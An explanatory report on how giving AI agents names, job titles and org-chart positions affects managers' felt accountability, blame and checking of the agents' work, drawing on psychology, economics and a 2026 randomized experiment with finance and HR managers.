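# How naming AI agents and giving them organizational positions affects human accountability

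## What it means to give an AI agent a name and a place in the organization

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions toward a goal, such as sending messages or changing records, rather than only returning text. Some companies present their agents as members of staff by giving them a name, a job title, a human manager or a place on the organizational chart, and by calling them "digital employees", "teammates" or "coworkers". BNY (Bank of New York Mellon) had more than 100 digital employees by October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). In this report, "AI employee" means any AI agent that an organization presents as holding a role, whatever the underlying software.

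When an AI agent makes a mistake, a person or company is still responsible for it. Researchers have begun to study whether giving the agent a name and a title changes how people see that responsibility and how carefully they check its work before it goes out.

### An invoice clerk called Heath Ledger

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the practice with an invented example. A mid-sized firm adds an AI employee named Heath Ledger to its finance department and puts it in charge of accounts payable (the bills the firm owes) and the general ledger (the master record of its accounts). The finance team's workflow chart shows Heath Ledger as responsible for taking in and routing invoices. The agent has a job title, a job description and a monthly performance review. Staff write to it through a shared inbox or a chat thread, much as they would write to a human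 clerk, instead of each opening a program and typing in a prompt.

When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date, and matches the invoice to a purchase order in the firm's system. It then drafts a short memo on any discrepancies, such as a missing order number, a price that does not match or an unusual quantity. For routine cases, it prepares an approval packet with a summary, supporting links and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold. Without human involvement, it sends the packet to the budget owner, asks the person who submitted the invoice for missing documents, or schedules the invoice for the next payment run. It cannot release the money until a human manager, who remains the formal approver, signs off.

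So the last safeguard is a person reading a packet that the agent prepared. If the memo leaves out a discrepancy, the manager will find it only by opening the linked documents and redoing part of the matching, which takes up time the firm presumably bought the agent to save.

Although the firm is fictional, 23% of the managers whom Wiles and colleagues surveyed said their own organization lists AI agents on its organizational chart. BNY's first digital employee for payments follows a similar pattern, according to an admiring profile by Microsoft, which supplies software to the bank. The agent reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment, queries a mapping service to find which country a place called "York" is in, checks the country code, and submits the corrected payment to a human for review.

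### Persona, title, reporting line, permissions

The AI agent Heath Ledger has a persona, meaning the name, voice, face, gender or character that people give to an AI system. It also has a job title, a reporting line to a human manager, and permissions to act in the firm's systems. Similarly, each of BNY's digital employees has an avatar, an employee number in the corporate directory, login credentials, and a supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews the output. A company can grant any of these features alone, although they come together so often that it is easy to treat them as one.

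Personas came first. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, cites Microsoft's Clippy, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, none of which held a position in an organization. BNY's internal AI platform is another example. It is called Eliza, after the wife of the bank's founder, Alexander Hamilton, and staff use it, but it has no job of its own.

A persona may encourage anthropomorphism, which Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo define in *On seeing human* (2007) as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman agents. A company supplies the persona, while anthropomorphism happens in the mind of the person looking at the machine. Either can occur without the other. People plead with unnamed printers, and many use Alexa as a kitchen timer without thinking of it as humanlike.

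A firm can give an AI agent a job title regardless of what the software can do. Bousquette reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* that other banks may call "AI agents" what BNY calls "digital workers", so similar software can have a job title at one bank and none at another. A firm could also give the title "accounts payable specialist" to a chatbot that can only draft text. An agent with a title doesn't necessarily have a boss, either. At HurumoAI, a half-joking start-up whose only human is the journalist Evan Ratliff, two agents called Kyle Law and Megan Flores are his cofounders, which makes them his peers on paper.

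An AI agent can formally report to a manager who has little authority over it. In Entra Agent ID, a product for managing the identities of agents inside a company, Microsoft separates three human roles. An owner is the technical administrator, who can change the agent's settings and credentials. A sponsor answers for the agent's business purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. A manager is responsible for the agent within the hierarchy, sees it listed as a direct report in the administration screen, and can request access rights for its account, but has no authority to modify or delete it. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new agent identity, while the owner and manager are optional. It does not require the agent to have a human name or a face.

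Finally, permissions don't require a persona or title. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), gives the examples of updating a customer database and making a payment, both of which an anonymous script can do. Before its digital employees, BNY tried software bots that followed a fixed script through each screen of its payment systems. Microsoft's profile calls them simply "the bots".

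A label can change while the software stays the same. Wiles and colleagues note that an AI employee is often the same technology as an agent that a person operates directly. Emma Wiles, the study's lead author, gave the example of a spreadsheet in an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks they made it, she said, but someone who starts calling the spreadsheet Steve may eventually believe that Steve made it. Researchers call the first description "tool framing", where a person made the output with a tool, and the second "employee framing", where an AI employee made it. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, an article for MIT Technology Review, dismisses the employee label as "a branding exercise" that does not make the tool any better suited to the job.

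That is true of the label, but less clearly true of everything companies do under it. BNY calls a bundle of agents a "solution". Its chief executive, Robin Vince, says a solution becomes a digital employee once it has a login and an email address, so that "it can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment". A solution that becomes an "employee" in this sense gains new powers and can therefore do damage in new ways.

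The distinction also matters for evidence. Suppose a company names its agent, puts it on the organizational chart and lets it schedule payments, all in the same week, and errors then rise. Nobody could tell whether the staff had grown careless because of the name or the agent had more chances to make mistakes. Wiles and colleagues point out that real organizations choose both which systems to deploy and how to describe them, so comparing companies that have AI employees with companies that do not will not isolate the effect of the description. An experiment can isolate that effect by keeping the work the same and changing only the description.

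### One budget error, four different questions

This example helps to distinguish accountability, blame, liability and oversight, which people confuse in everyday speech. An AI agent drafts a department's budget and lists a $400,000 maintenance contract as $40,000. The department's manager approves the draft. The company spends the apparently spare money elsewhere, pays the maintenance firm late, and owes a penalty under the contract.

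Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm or to bear a penalty for it. The agent cannot owe anything, and here the company owes the money regardless of what anyone in the office thinks about the agent.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", his word for whoever the actor has to answer to, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens sides with scholars who think the possibility of sanctions is essential, because without it the actor is merely providing information. Others hold that reporting and debate are enough. He prefers the word "consequences" to the harsher "sanctions", since an ombudsman may have no power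 to punish and still be very effective, and a ruined reputation can hurt as much as a fine.

In the budget case the manager is the actor and the finance director is the forum. If the agent were the actor instead, the consequences would be missing. Heath Ledger's monthly performance review resembles accountability in that software can log its steps and generate an explanation, and a reviewer can question the explanation and mark the agent down. BNY is developing scorecards for its digital employees and a "structured offboarding" for when a better version comes along, and its payments team talks about coaching and retraining an agent as it would a new hire. These are sensible ways to maintain equipment, but the agent loses no pay, promotion or standing, and it is hard to see what else could serve as a consequence for it. If people still come to feel that the agent is the responsible party,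 there is a gap between whom they hold responsible and who can be made to answer. Wiles and colleagues call this gap an "accountability wedge".

Anyone in the organization can blame someone, because blame, unlike liability and accountability, needs no contract or hierarchy. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe blame as a moral judgment aimed at a person who caused or did something that violates a norm. They distinguish it from anger, which bad weather can provoke, and from judging that an event was bad or an action was wrong. The finance director may be furious about the penalty and think the budget is a disgrace, and still blame nobody. Blame also needs grounds. Malle and colleagues argue that people accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but not "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". For an unintended error like this one, the usual grounds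 are that the person could and should have prevented it.

On that theory, only a person or a group can be the target of blame. But Krass reports that one manager's organization has an agent called Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. To cover such cases, blame in this field means the judgment that someone or *something* is at fault for a bad outcome. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who talk this way really think the software is at fault or are only using its name as shorthand.

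Oversight comes earlier than the other three. It means checking an agent's work and correcting, stopping or escalating it when needed. Escalating means asking another person to review the work before anyone approves it. In the budget case, oversight was the manager's chance to open the contract and compare the figures. Bovens says that accountability concerns what has already happened, but that it also serves prevention. A manager who expects hard questions later has a reason to open the contract now.

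Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, insists that humans must remain accountable but concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. The ministry's announcement also cites automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable before. A reviewer will probably check Heath Ledger's thousandth packet more quickly than its first, whatever the firm calls the agent.

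Oversight, accountability, blame and liability can occur in almost any combination. A manager who opened the contract but misread one line did exercise oversight. She is still accountable, though her colleagues may blame her very little. If another manager signs without reading and the office blames the agent, the finance director can still call the manager in to explain. The company owes the penalty in either case.

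### The reasons companies give

Leaders may have reasons to present an AI as an employee even if it cannot answer for anything. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the study that introduced Heath Ledger, describe two in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article. Some leaders expect staff to find AI less strange if it seems more human, and some want to show investors, customers or people inside the firm how ambitious the company is about AI. This summary comes from critics of the practice, who don't report how many leaders hold each view. The wish to signal ambition is plausible, though. Vince promoted BNY's use of AI on a call after the bank reported its earnings, and presented the bank as an exception to a study in which 95% of companies got no return on their AI investment.

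Vendors have the simpler motive of selling a product. Microsoft has marketed autonomous agents as a way to "scale your team", and Amazon's customer-service business, Amazon Connect, has promised "intelligent teammates". If a product resembles an extra colleague, buyers will presumably compare its price with a salary rather than with the price of other software, which makes it look cheaper.

A more serious case for the practice rests on management. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees by giving them defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. He argues that this helps leaders decide which work belongs to people and which to machines, makes the agent's contribution easier to understand, and improves adoption because staff see the agent as a solution to a specific frustration. He also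 wants humans to stay responsible for oversight and risk. BNY's narrow job descriptions fit this reasoning. According to Microsoft's profile, the payments agent is trustworthy and auditable because its scope is tight. If a chart shows which person an agent reports to, everyone at least knows whom to ask.

But a firm can do almost everything on Fuller's list without giving the agent a persona. It can write down the agent's duties, limit its permissions, test it every month and put a named person in charge of it while calling it "invoice software, version 3". The benefits of good management are therefore weak evidence for using a human name or the word "employee". The case for those labels has to rest on familiarity, adoption and signaling, and Kropp and colleagues found no meaningful rise in people's intent to adopt the technology.

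Naming an agent and giving it a position may bring these gains, but it also raises three questions about the people around it. When the agent makes a mistake, do they blame themselves, the agent, their team, or the leaders who deployed it? How closely do they check its work before approving it? When they have doubts, do they correct the work themselves, stop the agent, or pass the matter to someone else? The answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, a manager might blame the agent, Heath Ledger, for last month's error and therefore read this month's packets twice.

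## Why a name or a job title might change who feels responsible

No single theory covers AI agents with job titles, so researchers borrow from psychology, economics and the sociology of organizations. Most of the borrowed work was published long before any company had such an agent, and the theories conflict. Some imply that people will blame the software more and the manager less, others that people will blame the manager more. The theories also differ on whether people will check the agent's work less, and several don't address that question.

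### Seeing a clerk in the software

According to *On seeing human*, people anthropomorphize a thing more when their knowledge of humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit it, when they want to understand and predict what it will do, and when they lack human company.

All of these could apply to Heath Ledger, the invented invoice agent. A human name and a job in accounts payable make the manager draw on what they know about clerks. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 framework for research on robots, lists voice, gestures and perceived membership of one's own group among the cues that have this effect, so calling the agent a "teammate" might have some of the same effect as giving it a face. The wish to predict an agent's behavior matters most when the agent is erratic, so staff may think of it as a person just when they most need to check it. Someone who works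 from home and spends the day in a chat thread with the agent may think of it as a person because they want a colleague.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that presenting a language model as an assistant or an agent easily leads users to apply the expectations they have of humans. Knowing that the agent is software may do little to prevent this.

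A manager who pictures an AI agent as a clerk has someone to blame for mistakes. How closely she checks the agent's work depends on the kind of clerk she pictures. She would skim a packet from a trusted veteran but read a trainee's line by line.

Research on which mental capacities people attribute to different beings leads to a narrower prediction. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports on 2,399 online surveys in which people compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including an infant, an adult man, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and the sociable robot Kismet. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or planning, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. The ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups. "Experience" included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and "agency" included self-control, morality,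 memory, planning, communication and thought.

Respondents' judgments of which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Their reluctance to harm a character correlated much more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

A job title, a list of duties and a performance target all suggest planning and self-control, while a cute avatar that says it is having a rough day suggests feelings. If Gray and colleagues' pattern carries over to offices, the title should attract blame and the avatar should attract sympathy, so giving an agent both may have conflicting effects. Whether the pattern carries over is very uncertain, because the correlations come from 13 characters, only one of them a machine, and the study didn't test whether giving a character a new title changed its ratings.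 Participants also weren't asked how carefully they would check anyone's work.

### Working out whom to blame

Malle and colleagues break blame into an ordered series of questions, which they call the path model. In the example of the budget where the agent entered a $400,000 contract as $40,000, the finance director first notices that something has violated a norm (budgets should be right). He then looks for a person or group that caused it. If he finds one, he asks whether they did it on purpose. If they did, he considers their reasons. If they didn't, he asks whether they had an obligation to prevent the error and the capacity to do so, meaning that they could have foreseen it and done something about it.

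Someone is a candidate for blame only if the norm applies to them because of their role or identity, and they can understand norms and adjust their behavior to fit. A job title gives the software a role. It does not give it the ability to follow norms, although an agent that can recite the expenses policy may seem to have that ability too.

But an organizational chart that gives the agent a role also makes the manager its boss. Malle and colleagues cite a finding by Hamilton that people higher in a hierarchy have stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and draw more blame when those outcomes occur. So when the agent is framed as an employee rather than a tool, the manager becomes the supervisor who failed to stop the error instead of the person who made it. The path model doesn't settle which is worse for her. That probably depends on how easily she could have checked the agent's work.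 In another study that Malle and colleagues cite, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident once the researchers drew attention to the precaution of putting on a seat belt. A log showing that the manager had the budget open for nine seconds would presumably also increase blame, by drawing attention to the check she could have made.

*Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the path model, stresses that blame can hurt the person who voices it as well as its target, so communities demand evidence for it. Software can't be hurt and won't argue back, so colleagues might ask for less evidence before saying that Kevin, the agent in Krass's example, had made a mistake. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman replies to Malle and colleagues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other. If so, "Kevin did it" could begin as office shorthand and gradually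 change what people believe about the cause.

The path model concerns judgments after the fact. It bears on checking only if the reviewer anticipates them.

### Why a reviewer puts in the effort

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people's judgment changes when they expect to have to justify it. Wiles and colleagues draw on it to argue that people examine material more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate them. A manager who signs off on a tool's draft feels that she is signing her own work and expects to verify it. If the same draft comes from an AI employee, she feels that she is supervising and that whoever produced the draft is responsible for its mistakes. Calling the agent an employee should therefore reduce both her sense of responsibility and the effort she puts into checking.

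Even when people feel accountable, their judgment often doesn't improve. Lerner and Tetlock asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms have no beneficial effect. People think more self-critically when they know before deciding that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Many invoice approvals don't meet these conditions. If the finance director plainly wants every invoice paid by Friday, a manager who feels highly accountable to him may check less, because approving them all is the easy way to satisfy him.

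*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter about intelligence analysts, distinguishes being accountable for an error from being accountable for failing to catch it. A reviewer may believe that the agent made the error and still accept that catching it was her job. Describing the agent as an employee weakens her checking only if it leads her to treat the two as the same responsibility.

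Economists reach a similar prediction without appealing to feelings. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but learning enough to do so takes effort. If she stays uninformed, she does best to approve the proposal, because her own guess might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority despite having no formal right to decide.

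The superior has less reason to inform herself when the subordinate is more likely to be informed and his preferred project benefits her more. Let B be what she gains from her own preferred project, e the chance that the subordinate has informed himself, and a the fraction of B that she can expect from the project he prefers. She gets B if she learns everything and e × a × B on average if she learns nothing, so informing herself is worth B × (1 − e × a), before subtracting the cost of her effort. With B at $1,000, that is $750 when e and a are both 0.5, and $190 when both are 0.9.

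A title like "Senior accounts payable specialist" could make a manager overestimate how well informed an agent is (e), and a place on her own team could make her overestimate how far it shares her goals (a). Wiles and colleagues expect a similar effect, in which the manager keeps the formal right to approve but real authority moves to the agent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload also moves real authority to the subordinate, and a manager with six new digital direct reports is likely to be overloaded whatever they are called. Aghion and Tirole's reason for giving up control is that a subordinate with more authority shows more initiative. That reason doesn't transfer well to AI agents, because more authority doesn't make software try harder.

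In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a different reason why organizations inspect work lightly. They argued that organizations adopt departments, titles and procedures partly because society considers them proper, whether or not they improve the work. This formal structure brings legitimacy, and people then tend to assume in good faith that whoever holds a post is doing the job. Organizations avoid close inspection because it would threaten that assumption.

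Wiles and colleagues infer from this that managers should respond to the label "AI employee" where a company already lists agents on its organizational chart, because there it is a real category, but that elsewhere it may be "cheap talk". Under the other theories, a name could have an effect at any company. Comparing the two kinds of company is therefore a useful test, and a randomized experiment on managers reviewing an AI employee's work makes that comparison.

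### Blame on the machine, blame on the nearest person

The accountability wedge is the gap between felt and enforceable responsibility. Suppose the staff in the budget case assign 60% of the responsibility to the manager and 40% to Heath Ledger. The company can discipline or retrain the manager, but it can't hold anyone accountable for the other 40%. When Wiles and colleagues asked one manager whose fault an AI's mistake would be, the manager dismissed the idea of penalizing the AI but still excused the human, saying "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

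The responsibility gap is an older and more radical idea, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias proposed in a 2004 article of the same name. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they know what it will do and can control it. A machine that keeps learning once it is in use may behave in ways neither could predict or prevent. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for such behavior, and that the machine can't be held responsible either.

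Matthias's argument is about who deserves blame, whereas the wedge is about whom people believe to be responsible. Both fit with blame moving from humans to the machine, although strictly speaking Matthias's gap leaves the blame with nobody. A name doesn't make the software less predictable, so it can't create a responsibility gap, but it can supply a culprit for people who feel there must be one. Matthias's argument also looks weak in the budget case. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would drop a zero from that particular contract, but the manager had the contract and could have read it.

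In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described blame shifting the other way, from technology to people. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public attention settled on the operators and pilots, who had confusing information and only partial control. The equivalent in the finance department is a manager who must approve 300 packets a day under her own name, though she can't read them all.

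This can happen even if the agent has no human name. A reporting line may be enough, because everyone then knows which manager to look to after a failure. It is less clear what the manager will do beforehand. If she sees the danger, she has a reason to check more, or to escalate doubtful packets so that someone else signs them too.

These ideas conflict less than they seem to, because they can describe different people's judgments. The manager may feel that the mistake was Heath Ledger's while the director above her thinks it was entirely hers. Experiments on blame when people and AI share work mostly measure onlookers' judgments, which can't show how responsible the reviewer felt when she clicked "approve".

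### What a check is worth to the person doing it

A small calculation shows how a modest shift in felt responsibility could produce a large change in behavior. The numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. A reviewer checks an item when

chance of an error × cost of the error × chance of catching it × share of the cost she feels > cost of checking

Suppose one item in ten contains an error, an error costs the company $1,000, a check catches 60% of errors, and checking takes $27 worth of the reviewer's time. A check therefore saves the company an average of $60. If the reviewer feels 50% of the cost of an error as her own, a check is worth $30 to her and she does it. If the agent's new title lowers that share to 40%, the check is worth only $24 to her and she skips it.

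If all items are identical, she checks every one until her share falls below 0.45, then checks none. In a real office, some items are quicker to check than others, so the fall would be more gradual. The company would want her to check in either case, since each check takes $27 of her time and saves it $60 on average. Over a thousand items, not checking saves the company $27,000 of her time but loses it $60,000 in errors she would have caught.

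The value of the check would also fall to $24 if the title left her share at 0.5 but persuaded her that errors occur in 8% of items. Someone who saw only that she had stopped checking could not tell whether she felt less responsible or trusted the agent more, so researchers have to ask participants about both.

She might also stop with no title involved. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The worker makes no mistakes of reasoning and knows exactly how reliable the AI is. Their formula for the value of checking closely resembles the one above:

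chance the AI is wrong × (worker's stake × chance that redoing the task succeeds − cost of redoing it) × chance of catching the error − cost of checking

The "stake" is what the worker personally gains from success plus what he loses from failure. It plays the same role as the felt share, but it reflects actual incentives. In the paper's default example, the worker's stake is 14 units and the institution's is 26, so the worker's is a little over half as large. Because of this gap, some workers skip checks that the institution would have wanted.

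Huang and colleagues prove that workers sort into three groups: those who do the task by hand, those who delegate and check, and those who delegate and accept whatever comes back. Tiny differences in skill at spotting errors can move a worker abruptly from one group to another. A more accurate AI can reduce a worker's value to the institution by tempting people who are poor at checking to delegate. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an account of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, similarly warns that more reliable AI may make human oversight harder and costlier to motivate. The invoice example shows why, since halving the error rate to 5% means the reviewer must feel 90% of the cost of an error before a $27 check is worth her while.

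Huang and colleagues illustrate how to estimate the quantities in their model using one clinician from a radiology dataset. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14, and the clinician with the AI did so in 15, in about a third less time. Under the model's assumptions, these results imply that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician's results with and without the AI differ by only two cases, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model rather than a test of it.

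Huang and colleagues' model doesn't include names or titles, but a title could lower the stake the worker feels or raise his estimate of the AI's accuracy. In an extension of the model, workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much and do more damage. The model doesn't cover escalation, because it considers a single worker with no colleague to ask. Its main lesson about AI employees is that a firm whose managers approve Heath Ledger's packets with little scrutiny has not yet shown that the name is the cause, since they might approve packets from "invoice software, version 3" at the same rate.

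The table sets out what each theory implies when a company gives an agent a name or position and leaves the software alone.

| Theory | Who gets the blame | How closely people check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | The agent gets more | Less if it seems like a veteran, more if it seems like a trainee |
| Mind perception | The agent gets more if it seems able to plan and control itself | No direct prediction |
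| Path model of blame | The agent if people accept it as a candidate, the manager if they focus on her duty to prevent errors | No direct prediction |
| Accountability wedge | The agent gets more, though it can't answer for anything | Less, because the manager feels less answerable |
| Formal and real authority | No direct prediction | Less if the title makes the agent seem better informed or more loyal |
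| Formal structure as legitimacy | The agent gets more, but only where its role is official | Less, in the same companies |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody deserves it, and the agent is a convenient culprit | No direct prediction |
| Moral crumple zone | The manager who approved the work | More if she sees the blame coming |
| Rational under-checking | No direct prediction | No change unless the label alters her stake or her estimate of the AI |

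## A randomized experiment on managers reviewing an AI employee's work

In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues gave several hundred managers the same error-filled documents and varied only who they said had drafted them: an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Calling the AI an employee rather than a tool made almost no difference for the managers as a whole. It does seem to have mattered for the minority whose companies already list AI agents on an organizational chart. Most press coverage of the study is about the results for that minority, though much of it omits this limitation.

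The paper's draft of March 13, 2026 contains the full tables. According to HCAMag, the July 1 version, retitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", still reported a main drop in performance of about 16%, found only at companies that list agents on a chart. Wiles and colleagues had changed the title again by late November. The blogger Ragnar Heil summarized that version and gave the drop as 17%, with the same figures for escalation and accountability as in March.

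### Five documents in twenty minutes

The researchers recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance through a commercial network of experts. All of them worked in the private sector and reviewed job descriptions or budgets at least once a quarter. In the first session, they answered questions about AI at their company and checked one short document, which provided a baseline for each person's skill. Of these, 857 returned for the second session. The researchers dropped 44 for failing an attention check (an item that told them to answer "3"), which left 813.

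Each manager then had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Before starting, each manager read one of three introductions, assigned at random.

The 261 finance and HR managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents with a generative AI tool, which they had "recently started using". The 274 in the AI employee group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organizational chart. The 278 in the human group read much the same about a person called Alex, and also that Alex was a recent hire from a similar job elsewhere.

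Wiles and colleagues asked participants afterwards who had drafted the documents. About 76% of the tool group answered correctly, compared with 89% of the AI employee group and 74% of the human group. The researchers kept those who answered incorrectly in the analysis, which is the safer choice in a randomized study but tends to shrink any measured difference between the groups.

### Scoring the reviews

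The main measure of review quality, called F1, combines two simpler ones. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that point to real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that she flags. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and she flags 12 passages, 8 of them rightly. Her precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and her recall is 8/20, or 0.40. The formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

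which gives her 0.50. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a manager can't score well by flagging every line (perfect recall, terrible precision) or by flagging a single glaring mistake (the reverse). Wiles and colleagues added up each manager's flags across all the documents she reviewed before calculating her score. They have scores for 713 managers, because the other 100 submitted no reviewed documents. The share who submitted nothing was similar in all three groups.

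To measure escalation, the researchers first asked whether the manager would like someone to review the documents again. Nearly everyone said yes, including 97% of the tool group. The researchers had expected this, so they asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested a second review would gain three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lose three if she had caught more than half. If she declined, her number of tickets stayed the same.

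The draft calls this second version "costly" escalation, which is a little misleading because the review has no price. Whether a manager gains or loses tickets by asking for help depends on her own performance. Average recall in the tool group was 0.41, so a manager with average recall would have gained tickets by asking. Only 46% of the group asked, and many of the others presumably overestimated their performance.

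Finally, each manager answered the question "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?" by dividing 100 points among herself, her team, the AI system, the organization's leadership and "other". This measures felt accountability for the documents in general, not blame for a particular error. The managers answered without having been told which errors they had missed.

### Almost nothing on average

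Across all 813 managers, those who thought they were reviewing an AI employee's drafts did about as well as those who thought the drafts came from a tool. The two groups' average F1 scores differed by 0.003, and the tool group averaged 0.48. Given the margin of error, the true average effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03. A small effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely for managers like these.

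Requests for a second review, with tickets at stake, rose by 2 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Managers assigned themselves 1.5 points less of the accountability and the AI 3 points more. Only the increase for the AI hints at an average effect on the main outcomes, and it is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large up to one time in ten. Managers' confidence in signing off on the documents didn't change noticeably.

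The table compares these averages with the results at companies that list AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart. F1, recall and precision range from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Tool group, all companies | Effect of AI employee framing, all companies | Tool group, companies with agents on a chart | Effect of AI employee framing, companies with agents on a chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
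| Recall | 0.41 | −0.003 | 0.37 | −0.071 |
| Precision | 0.71 | −0.026 | 0.70 | −0.077 |
| Second review requested, tickets at stake | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability kept by the manager | 59 | −1.5 | 51 | −9.3 |
| Accountability given to the AI | 14 | +3.1 | 19 | +8.4 |
| Accountability given to the team | 21 | −2.6 | 21 | +2.8 |
| Accountability given to leadership | 5 | 0.0 | 8 | −2.7 |

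### Companies where the chart already has AI on it

Among the 23% of managers whose companies list AI agents on such a chart, the AI employee framing lowered F1 by 0.069 from 0.44, the 16% drop reported in the paper's abstract. Requests for a second review rose from 50% to about 72%. Managers assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. Wiles and colleagues describe the responsibility as moving toward "the system and the broader organization", but the share assigned to leaders, who had presumably decided to put AI on the chart, fell slightly.

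At the other companies, the framing hardly changed any of these measures. Wiles and colleagues had predicted roughly this result from Meyer and Rowan's theory of formal structure. It is evidence against the simpler explanation that a human-sounding name is enough to make anyone see software as an employee. But ALEX-3 is a fairly weak test of that explanation, because it sounds about as much like a machine's name as a person's.

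Wiles told HCAMag that weaker checking and more escalation occurred together because managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". She said they don't necessarily think the AI's work is good, but feel that it is already not their job. Greater trust in ALEX-3 would be an odd explanation, since people who trust a draft have less reason to ask for a second opinion. The November version calls the pattern a "hot potato" effect. According to Heil's summary, Wiles and colleagues add that asking for another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone", and so may reduce the blame the manager receives.

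That reading is plausible, but managers who knew they had checked less may instead have wanted a second review simply because the ticket game rewarded it. Their reported confidence in signing off was no lower than the other companies' results would predict. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but a five-point scale measures confidence only roughly.

### What happened when the employee was human

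The third group shows whether managers react to an AI employee as they would to any subordinate. Managers across the whole sample divided accountability approximately as follows, with the remainder going to "other".

| Who drafted the documents, according to the introduction | Manager | Team | AI system | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 59 | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| AI employee | 58 | 19 | 17 | 5 |
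| Human employee | 56 | 33 | 0 | 8 |

Managers assigned themselves a little under 60 points in every case. When the drafter was human, the points that would have gone to the AI went mostly to the team. The team's points probably included Alex's share, because the form had no line for Alex. Managers could assign ALEX-3 points under "AI system" and also under "team", since it was supposedly a member of the department. The study therefore doesn't show whether managers hold an AI employee more or less accountable than a human in the same job.

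The human and tool groups had almost identical F1 scores overall, so the managers as a whole didn't check a person's work any better than a tool's. The two groups differed only at companies with AI agents on their org chart. At those companies, the human group scored about 5 points higher on F1 (out of 100) than the tool group, requested a second review 14 points less often and kept 6 more points of accountability. The AI employee framing had the opposite effect on all three measures. Wiles and colleagues conclude from this that managers see an AI employee as distinct from both a tool and a human subordinate.

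This contrast makes it harder to argue that the managers relaxed simply because someone else had written the first draft. Wiles and colleagues also present it as a formal check, repeating their main analysis with the human group as the point of comparison. But the estimates of how much the AI employee effect differs between the two kinds of company are identical to the third decimal place in both analyses. They have to be, because the formula treats the tool and human groups alike in this respect and changing the reference group only rearranges it, so the check just restates the main result.

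### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The subgroup is small. If it included 23% of the 813 managers, it had about 187 people, or roughly 60 in each of the three groups, and fewer for F1. The rise in escalation from 50% to 72% amounts to 13 or 14 people answering differently.

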